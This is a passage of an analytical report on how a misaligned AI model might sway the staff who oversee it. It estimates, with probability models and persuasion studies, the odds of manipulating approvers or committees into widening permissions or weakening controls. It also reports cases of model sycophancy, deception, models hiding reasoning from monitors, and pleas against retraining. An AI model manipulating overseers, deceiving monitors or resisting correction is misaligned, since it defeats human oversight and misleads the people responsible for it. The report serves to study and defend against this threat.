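Lain and colleagues also found that reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. A model that approached hundreds of people at once could still succeed before anyone acted on a report. More importantly, reporting works well against crude attempts but poorly against subtle ones, because slanted advice may look like ordinary help, while a phishing email looks suspicious to many of the people who receive it. If only 1 in 1,000 of those who resisted the model reported anything, its chance of success among 1,000 people would be about 63%.

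### Two approvers and one model

Two-person approval helps even when nobody reports anything. If a model has a 1 in 500 chance of swaying each approver, and the two respond independently, the chance that it sways both is 1/500 × 1/500, or 1 in 250,000.

That figure is for one particular pair of people. A company with 1,000 well-placed staff has almost 500,000 possible pairs, and a 59% chance of employing at least two people the model would sway. If an employee can choose who approves a request, and asks the model whom to choose, two such people may well end up paired. If the company assigns the second approver at random, a swayed employee will be paired with another only about one time in 500. Most of the benefit of requiring a second approver therefore depends on who picks that person.

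The calculation also assumes that the approvers' errors are unrelated. But two engineers may read the same model's summary of a change, ask that model whether the change is safe, and get the same misleading answer. This is common-cause influence. Reliability engineers have a standard way of handling the equivalent problem in machines, where two backup pumps protect much less than their separate failure rates suggest if one flood can disable both.

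Engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar components at once. Applied to approvers, it is the share of their susceptibility that comes from common-cause influence. The chance that the model sways both is then approximately

βs + ((1 − β)s)²

With s at 1 in 500 and β at 10%, the βs term, which covers the shared cause, is 0.0002, and the squared term, which covers two separate successes, is about 0.000003. The total is about 1 in 4,900, roughly 50 times the figure for independent approvers.

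| Share of susceptibility that is common-cause (β) | Chance that the model sways both approvers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 42,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 4,900 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100% | 1 in 500 |

With β at 10%, a third approver hardly helps, because the odds only go from about 1 in 4,900 to about 1 in 5,000. If the approvers were independent, the odds would go from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 125 million. Giving the second approver a separate source of information would help far more than adding a third.

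The 10% is only an illustration. Engineers can score machinery against a checklist instead of guessing. One such method, from *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), adds up scores on eight factors and gives a β of 0.3 to a system with the worst score on all of them. No such checklist seems to exist for people who share an AI adviser. The β for two colleagues who rely on one model for most of their information might well exceed 0.3.

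It can be hard to see that several opinions come from the same model. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI falsely tells him that an adviser is undermining him. A colleague's remark and a think-tank report seem to confirm the claim, but both trace back to the same AI. Similarly, an approver who asks a colleague for a second opinion could be getting the same model's opinion again if the colleague has just consulted it.

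Giving the second approver another company's model may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Those models are now old, and the study measured honest forecasting errors, not deliberate manipulation. A hidden goal in one company's model needn't appear in another's, so a different model is still better protection than a second copy of the same one.

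Automated reviewers have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a number of judges k and an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

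People who take advice from a model may keep more of their independence than this. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI assistance made people's work more alike, which suggests that some of the dependence passes to users. But Spiro looked for the models' errors in experienced human forecasters' predictions after ChatGPT came out, and found no clear effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it rules out a large effect better than a small one. The forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer, unlike an engineer whose model is usually right.

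### A small push on a whole committee

When the same model influences everyone making a decision, it can change the outcome even if nobody is strongly susceptible. For example, suppose a nine-member committee decides by majority whether to widen a model's permissions. If each member independently has a 40% chance of approving, the committee approves about 27% of the time. If advice from a model raises each member's chance to 45%, the committee approves about 38% of the time.

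*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard model that shows how little deference this takes. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. When the leader favours approval, a voter who would otherwise approve with probability p does so with probability p + π(1 − p). Raising that probability from 40% to 45% requires a π of only 1/12. Each voter still uses their own judgement on the other eleven votes in twelve, and could honestly say that they rarely defer to the AI model.

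When the AI adviser recommends refusal instead, each member's chance of approving falls to about 37% and the committee's to about 20%. The committee's chance of approving therefore ranges from 20% to 38%, depending on the recommendation. On 20 similar proposals a year, an adviser that always recommended approval would produce about two extra approvals.

Committees are supposed to help because members' separate mistakes cancel out. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that this benefit weakens when many voters respond to the same message. The effect would be very hard to see in the minutes. In Karge's model, if the adviser favours approval as often as the members do, the correlation between any two members' votes is π², which here is less than 1%. A company would have a much better chance of noticing the effect if it recorded the model's recommendations and compared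 the votes with them. Even then, members might agree with the model simply because some proposals are better than others.

This influence is not necessarily harmful. A committee that follows good advice on one vote in twelve makes better decisions. But a test that detects only individuals who do something drastic on a model's behalf would miss this kind of influence, whether the advice was good or bad.

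### Which inputs are known

The company can count some of these inputs, though outsiders mostly can't. It knows how many people it employs, and its access records show who can copy weights, change training code or approve a release. Its logs show how much each of them uses the models. It could also run drills, as companies already do for phishing, to estimate how often staff report crude attempts at influence.

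M is less certain than it appears from access records, because many people have leverage without special permission. A researcher who interprets an ambiguous safety test and the person who drafts the chief executive's briefings may both deserve to be counted. If each person has a 1 in 500 chance of being a success, the chance of at least one success is 86% when M is 1,000 and 33% when M is 200.

Any figure for susceptibility, s, is a guess. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes trials with almost 100,000 participants, but these did not test AI staff under pressure to weaken their own company's controls. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested manipulation aimed at goals such as disabling oversight or obtaining model weights. Showing that s is very low would also take many participants.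 If a model fails to sway any of n people, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. Showing that s is below 1 in 500 would therefore take about 1,500 people, none of them swayed. For 1 in 10,000 it would take about 30,000, which is probably more than any AI developer's entire research staff.

The common-cause share is also a guess, and a harder one to improve. Even with machines, engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). For AI influence on staff, nobody has good figures for either rate.

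The chance that a model tries to manipulate staff at all is probably the most important guess. If there were a 1% chance that the company's model was disposed to try, the 86% would become 0.86%. Having more staff would not reduce this uncertainty, because they all use the same model. Most likely nobody would face an attempt, but if the model did try, all 1,000 well-placed people could face one.

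## Are AI company staff easier or harder to sway than other people?

No published study appears to have measured how easily a model can sway people who work at AI companies. Dassanayake and colleagues come closest, arguing that these companies have structural weaknesses that make manipulation easier and that a model could keep trying to manipulate many employees without tiring or hesitating. These are reasons to worry about the workplace, but they don't show how staff would respond.

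The rest of the evidence comes from survey participants, students, open-source programmers and ordinary chatbot users. It suggests that staff are probably somewhat harder to sway than the public on questions they can check quickly, such as whether a piece of code works. There is little reason to think they are harder to sway than anyone else on questions where they find out slowly, or never, whether the model was right.

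### Knowledge of the subject

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments and gives a baseline for ordinary people. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The average persuasive condition moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move them by an estimated 15.9. Models persuaded mostly by filling the conversation with checkable claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

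Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. This is only limited evidence that a model wouldn't gain much from knowing an engineer well, because the models in the experiments had only a person's stated opinion and a few demographic details, far less than a model could learn from months of working with someone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers later and more direct evidence on knowledge. Its experiments compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. AI moved opinions by 7.0 points more than the humans among participants who knew less about the issue, and by 5.4 points more among those who knew more. Knowledge seems to have reduced AI's lead by about a quarter, though the comparison doesn't show how much it reduced AI's own effect. Participants were also bad at noticing errors.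 Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Expertise protected people from persuasion even less in experiments on factual questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for a particular answer, right or wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers.

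Very few of those participants were experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Confidence did help people who started with the correct answer: the model's predicted success rate was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. An engineer who has spent years on one training system is confidently right about it far more often than a student guessing at a physics puzzle, so expertise probably protects staff within their own specialities. It may protect them very little outside those specialities, because a security engineer who asks a model about alignment research is in much the same position as the student.

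Need for cognition, the psychological term for a liking for effortful thought, predicted resistance better than any other personal trait measured. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were swayed about 4 percentage points less often. Research jobs probably attract people with this trait, but the advantage it gives them is small.

### Knowledge of how models work

AI staff also know how models work, and two experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge can help people resist a model's influence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants a short tutorial in which they played a model being trained. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met a model that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a certain hotel. The tutorial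 reduced the odds of going along with the model by 42%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

AI researchers know much more about training than the tutorial taught, but participants who already described themselves as expert or experienced with AI were not clearly more resistant than the rest. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and people may be poor judges of their own skill. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills similarly did not predict how they handled a model's answers in a science task.

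The tutorial may also have worked partly as a reminder. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a reminder on its own in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation, they told some participants that developers or users can prompt models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this roughly halved the change in people's views. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

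Anyone at an AI company would already know everything in that warning. But the participants read it just before the conversation, while an engineer in her fortieth conversation of the week may not have it in mind. Colleagues who share examples of the model's failures could regularly remind her, but nobody seems to have tested whether the effect lasts when people hear the same warning every week.

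Suspicion may also have to be about the particular model and subject before it makes people harder to sway. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who had read that a model was politically biased rated it as less persuasive. Staff who believe their own company's model is unusually honest might not be suspicious of it, even if they are readily suspicious of a competitor's.

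### Seeing the model make mistakes

Staff see their models fail every day. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that seeing failures teaches people when to be careful only if they find out for certain that the model was wrong.

In one of them, each participant had four conversations with a model that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth, the model argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure of. When the researchers had revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had been right changed the participant's mind 67% of the time, and the model that had been wrong did so 21% of the time. When they had not revealed the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could be due to chance, so these participants were about as easy to mislead after four false arguments as after four true ones.

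Participants who received no feedback showed some awareness, since they were less likely to accept the false arguments in the earlier conversations, but this didn't make them more careful in the last one. Even feedback didn't always change what people did. In another experiment, where participants were unsure of their final answer, they rated the always-wrong model's reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average but still took its advice 61% of the time.

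Staff get much more feedback on a model's code, which often fails within minutes if it doesn't work, than on its research advice. If a researcher runs one experiment instead of another on the model's advice, she may never learn what the other would have shown. If she accepts that a worrying test result is probably noise, she may not find out whether that was right until months later, if at all. Daily experience of the model's mistakes therefore probably protects staff better in coding than in the decisions that matter most for controlling AI.

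A model's good record in coding could even make the problem worse. A helpful record raised a model's success rate from 74% to 90% when the researchers compared its last conversation with first conversations in which it was equally likely to be arguing for the truth. A second method of comparison gave a less certain result. A good record did not help human advisers.

Participants also couldn't tell whether the model's false claims were mistakes or deliberate. An employee who takes a deliberately misleading answer for an ordinary error might just correct it or file a routine bug report, and nobody would look for a pattern.

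These conversations were short, took place in one sitting and carried no reward for accuracy. Most participants were students. AI staff have more at stake and more time to think, so they would probably do better, but they also use much more capable models than the experiments' GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Misjudging how much the model helps

Experienced programmers can misjudge whether a model is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

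The researchers also asked machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, to predict the result. As a group, the experts predicted that AI would cut the time taken by 38%. This may be the closest thing to a published test of how well AI company staff judge their products, although the group also included academics and the experts were forecasting other people's work.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR calls these figures very weak evidence, because many developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. In its February 2026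 progress report, METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest.

The first trial measured misjudgement, and no model was trying to mislead anyone. It is relevant because people used a tool for months, on work they knew thoroughly, without noticing whether it made them faster or slower. Someone who can't tell whether a model is saving her time might also struggle to tell whether it has shifted her priorities.

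People who feel faster can also overlook the extra work and problems they create for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites automatically collected records from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs and production incidents grew several times faster than those gains.

Some evidence suggests that people can correct for this bias once they know about it. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their having its earlier findings in mind. They may also do different kinds of work, or have overcorrected. METR suggests repeating the survey inside major AI companies, which would at least show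 whether their staff are more optimistic than other programmers.

Knowing more about AI can also increase overconfidence. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants judged videos that might have been made with AI. Those who had more AI literacy or used AI more did better, but they also overestimated their performance by more. AI staff probably have real skill but tend to rely on it too much. Someone who is sure they would notice manipulation has less reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

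People also underestimate how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%. On the easy versions, they predicted 20% but used it for 38%, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. A company that wants to know how much its staff rely on a model should therefore check its logs as well as ask them.

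### Heavy use

If long exposure made people more susceptible, staff would be among the first affected, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT, and those who used it most also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The researchers assigned voice or text and the type of conversation at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also measured attachment, and a person can depend on a model without being swayed by it.

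*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective use of AI to poorer monitoring of one's own thinking. Quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that would normally prompt someone to check. The effect seems strongest in novices, which again suggests that staff are safer within their specialities than outside them.

The best test of repeated persuasion found little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, which moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end,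 which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

People rarely encountered the hidden persuasion. About 40% of that group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Rarity only partly explains the result, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of a growing effect. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that repeated exposure to a model's arguments gradually sways its users. The effect appeared larger among the heaviest earlier users, although most differences between groups could have been due to chance.

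The chatbot could work basic income into only about 3.4% of conversations, but staff at an AI company discuss AI development with their model all day, so it wouldn't have to change the subject. Another test in the same project may be a better guide. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it more favourably to some of them. The views of that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

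The effect of a single conversation tends to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Staff who talk to a model every day may not have a similar break in which the effect could fade.

A small shift in average susceptibility can still matter because it changes how many people are extremely susceptible. Suppose that susceptibility follows a bell curve, and that only the most suggestible 1 person in 10,000 would do something drastic on a model's behalf. The table shows how that proportion would change if everyone's susceptibility shifted by the same amount.

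| Shift in everyone's susceptibility | People who would do something drastic |
|---|---|
| 0.55 standard deviations lower | 1 in 100,000 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.034 higher (as in eight weeks of hidden persuasion) | about 1 in 8,700 |
| 0.36 higher (as in one open conversation) | about 1 in 2,600 |
| 0.84 higher | 1 in 500 |

The first and last rows, which match the figures used earlier for sceptical staff and heavily exposed staff, both require larger shifts than the main trial produced. But in a separate survey experiment, Velez and colleagues found that one open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.815 with another. So shifts of roughly this size are possible, at least immediately after a conversation. The table is only a rough guide, because an opinion about basic income is very different from a willingness to help a model escape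 its controls, and the most suggestible people may not fit a bell curve.

### Why figures for the public don't carry over

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the model. At the same rates, a company of 5,000 people would have about four people in the first group and eight in the second.

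*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the model could be undermining the user's judgement. Examples included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and writing personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. At that rate, an engineer who has 5,000 conversations a year would have up to five severe cases.

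Neither figure should be applied to staff. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show that the model caused the symptoms, since some of those users would have been ill anyway. Anthropic's study measured the potential for harm and found much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in other areas, whereas most staff conversations are about work. People in demanding jobs are also healthier on average than the general population, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. But staff use the models more, and sometimes with fewer safeguards, so their rates could be higher or lower.

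OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures also describe a different problem, and neither would count a respected engineer who had come to trust the model slightly too much. She would seem perfectly normal, and she might have more influence over what happens to the model than a colleague who had developed delusions about it. The colleague would probably alarm the people around her, and they might stop relying on her judgement.

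### The people who take these jobs and how they work

Many AI company staff joined because they find AI exciting, and they may trust it more and be easier for it to persuade than the general public. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by it. But in the trial by Velez and colleagues, the difference in persuasion between people who trusted the chatbot and people who didn't could easily have been chance, and Fan and colleagues found no clear effect of trust. Some staff also joined because AI frightens them, and they may be among the hardest people to sway.

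Enthusiasm can also distort the evidence, because the people who rely most on a tool are the least willing to give it up for an experiment. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If an AI company asked staff to volunteer for a trial that meant working without its model, it would probably miss the people it most needed to study.

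No experiment seems to have tested whether people who think models may have moral status are easier for a model to influence, but it is a reasonable conjecture that they are. Someone who believes a model might suffer has a reason to help it that other people lack, so she might respond to a plea against retraining that a colleague would ignore. But she may also have thought about such pleas in advance and decided how to treat them. Even if she does respond, the model hasn't necessarily manipulated her, since the concern might be justified.

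The idea that long hours make staff easier to sway is also conjecture, but it is plausible because effortful thinking is linked to resistance to persuasion. Checking a model's argument is hard work, and a tired reviewer may skip it.

Secrecy could make staff easier to sway because it limits who can correct a mistake. An engineer who doubts an unreleased model's advice can't show the conversation to a friend outside the company. She can ask a colleague, but the colleague may have the same incentives and consult the same model. No study has tested this, although it fits with the finding that people were bad at judging an adviser when nobody told them the right answer.

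Many staff also own shares in their employer, which gives them a motive to believe that a product is ready or that a worrying result is noise. They would need little persuading to accept either conclusion from a model. The same shares could also make them more cautious, because a serious incident would cost them money. It is unknown which motive is stronger, but that probably depends on whether an incident seems likely and close.

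Long hours, secrecy and financial pressure are likely to peak together in the weeks before a major release, when staff also make some of their most important decisions about a model. If these conditions weaken people's judgement, a company that tested its staff in a quiet month would underestimate how easily they could be swayed before a release.

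## Have models influenced the people who build them, and when is that legitimate?

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer whom Google fired in 2022, is the best-known example of someone influenced by a model they worked on. No employee since seems to have publicly gone as far on a model's behalf. In several later cases, staff instead noticed faults in a model or opposed its release.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

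Lemoine had spent seven years at Google and worked in its Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased system for building chatbots, used discriminatory or hateful language, as Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. While they were discussing religion, he noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood and pressed further. Over what CNN (2022) described as thousands of messages, he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel.

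An exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics seems to have affected Lemoine more than most. The law puts a robot's survival below human orders and human safety, and Lemoine disliked it because it sounded to him like building mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked whether a butler was a slave. Lemoine answered that butlers earn a wage, and LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He told Tiku that LaMDA's apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

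In April 2022 Lemoine sent top executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?". A vice-president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of Responsible Innovation looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine also told a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct, and he invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. By his account in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and then chose to retain this one.

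Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a 200-person mailing list that LaMDA was sentient and asked colleagues to take good care of it, but nobody replied. He then went to the press, and Google fired him in July, citing persistent violations of its employment and data security policies.

Kahn (2022) found in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that almost every prominent AI researcher who commented thought Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA. The case is relevant here whether or not LaMDA could feel. Lemoine had studied computer science, knew he was talking to a program, and was employed to find its faults. Yet after months of conversation with a system far weaker than today's, he risked his career on its behalf.

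There is little reason to think LaMDA was trying to bring this about. A system that goes along with whatever the user assumes can strengthen a belief without having any aim of its own. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said it didn't. Lemoine said she had never treated it like one, so it had told her what she wanted to hear. She tried again, following his advice on phrasing, and the conversation flowed. His explanation applies just as well to his own evidence. Early in the interview he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked if that was true, and it agreed. Lemoine (2022) says in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator joined several sessions together and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies.

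Lemoine's own beliefs also shaped how he saw LaMDA. He was an ordained Christian mystic priest, and he said he had concluded in that role that LaMDA was a person, and only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment. Others in the industry may have influenced him too. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had tweeted that large models "may be slightly conscious", and Kahn describes researchers arguing over whether such talk had encouraged people like Lemoine.

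Lemoine had little leverage. He could embarrass Google and disclose confidential conversations, but there are no reports that he tried to copy LaMDA or alter its training, and he lost access to it when his leave began. His managers didn't share his belief. One of them, Agüera y Arcas, wrote of his own conversations with LaMDA in an article published that same week, "I felt the ground shift under my feet." He still rejected Lemoine's claim, which suggests that people can be moved by a model and still judge soundly what to do next.

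### An investor's posts

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, a managing partner at the venture capital firm Bedrock and an investor in OpenAI, published posts that worried people in the technology industry. According to *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025), he wrote that he had used ChatGPT to uncover a "non-government agency" that had harmed more than 7,000 people and "extinguished" 12 others. One software engineer publicly asked Lewis's friends or family to check on him. Lewis did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

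These facts don't show what ChatGPT told him or how much it shaped his beliefs, and they don't support conclusions about his health. He wasn't an OpenAI employee, and nothing public suggests that he tried to change anything at the company.

The case shows that a list of employees with sensitive permissions would leave out some influential people, because an investor can press a company's leaders about its plans without access to any of its systems. Lewis also posted publicly, so strangers could react within days. An investor who raised a model's ideas only in private meetings, and in more ordinary language, would probably worry far fewer people.

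### Two release decisions at OpenAI

A model can also influence a company's decision through its users, without changing the mind of anyone who has studied it closely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its account of how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

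Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But some of the experts who test each model by talking to it said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

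OpenAI went with the measurements over the testers' unease and completed the launch on 25 April. By the 27th it saw that something was wrong, and on the 28th it began withdrawing the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups as one of the signals for judging the trial. Users' liking for agreeable answers therefore affected both the model and the evidence for releasing it, which is an unusual form of common-cause influence. The testers had a different source of information, which is probably why they noticed something that didn't show up in the figures.

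However, the testers didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but hadn't listed it as something to test for, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company doesn't state how many testers objected, or how often testers feel the same unease about models that turn out fine. If they feel it before every launch, their warning in April was less impressive than it looks in hindsight.

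On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

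Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. If so, this is the clearest public example of internal users acting as a safeguard. They had early access to a very capable model and their employer had good commercial reasons to release it, but they found its faults and the company delayed the release in response.

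Still, the decision was easier than the one in 2025 because this time the tests supported the researchers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block launches based on human judgement even when the measurements looked good. The Astra decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep that promise, because the measurements looked bad. A model that passed its tests and had also earned the researchers' trust would be much harder to stop.

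Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. The risk of influence is another reason for that view, because when a company decides alone, everyone involved may have been using the model, or a closely related one, for months.

### Staff who warn against release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

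Many of these employees are alarmed, although they would be among the most trusting people anywhere if using a powerful model generally made people trust it. One reason may be what they see at work. Sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or offered a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

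Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are more likely than content ones to talk to a reporter. The article is good evidence that serious dissent exists, but not of how common it is. A researcher who believes her company's models are dangerous can also still accept bad advice from one, such as a wrong explanation of an odd test result.

Some people at the companies want to keep the most capable models internal and sell only limited access to their capabilities. That would protect the public from some risks, but it would make internal users more important, because they would be almost the only people in direct contact with the strongest models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

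### Why these cases can't be counted

None of these cases shows a model deliberately manipulating its developer's staff. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public record would probably look much the same whether such manipulation was rare or fairly common.

Nobody knows how many people the cases came from. The closest figure is from Google. NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reports the company's statement that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody except Lemoine had claimed it seemed alive. If the number was 500 and Lemoine was the only one affected, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Even the count of one is doubtful, because a collaborator at Google helped Lemoine present the evidence for sentience. Other people may have formed similar beliefs and kept quiet, especially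 after seeing what happened to him.

Each case also needed something to make it public. Google's executives had Lemoine's document in April 2022, but the public heard of it only in June, when he went to the press. Lewis published his own posts. The GPT-4o update had already reached users, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the problem secret. A single known case suggests about ten in total if one episode in ten becomes public, and about a hundred if one in a hundred does.

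The record is also likely to contain too many cases about sentience and too few about ordinary technical judgement, where a model's influence could do more damage. Reporters take an interest when an employee declares that a chatbot has a soul, but they are unlikely to hear about an evaluator who drops a sound test because a model persuaded her to, and she may never realise that it influenced her.

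Successful resistance by staff also goes unreported. When a tester's doubts lead a team to fix a model a month before launch, the company has nothing to announce. The Astra decision became known because the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Unreported cases might show that staff are a better safeguard than the public record suggests.

### When a company asks a model what it wants

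Lemoine asked LaMDA about its wishes on his own initiative. Anthropic now asks its models similar questions as a matter of policy and sometimes acts on the answers.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording any preferences they express about how it develops and uses later models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. It also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

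The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying customers. In its retirement interviews, Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside ordinary conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company set one up.

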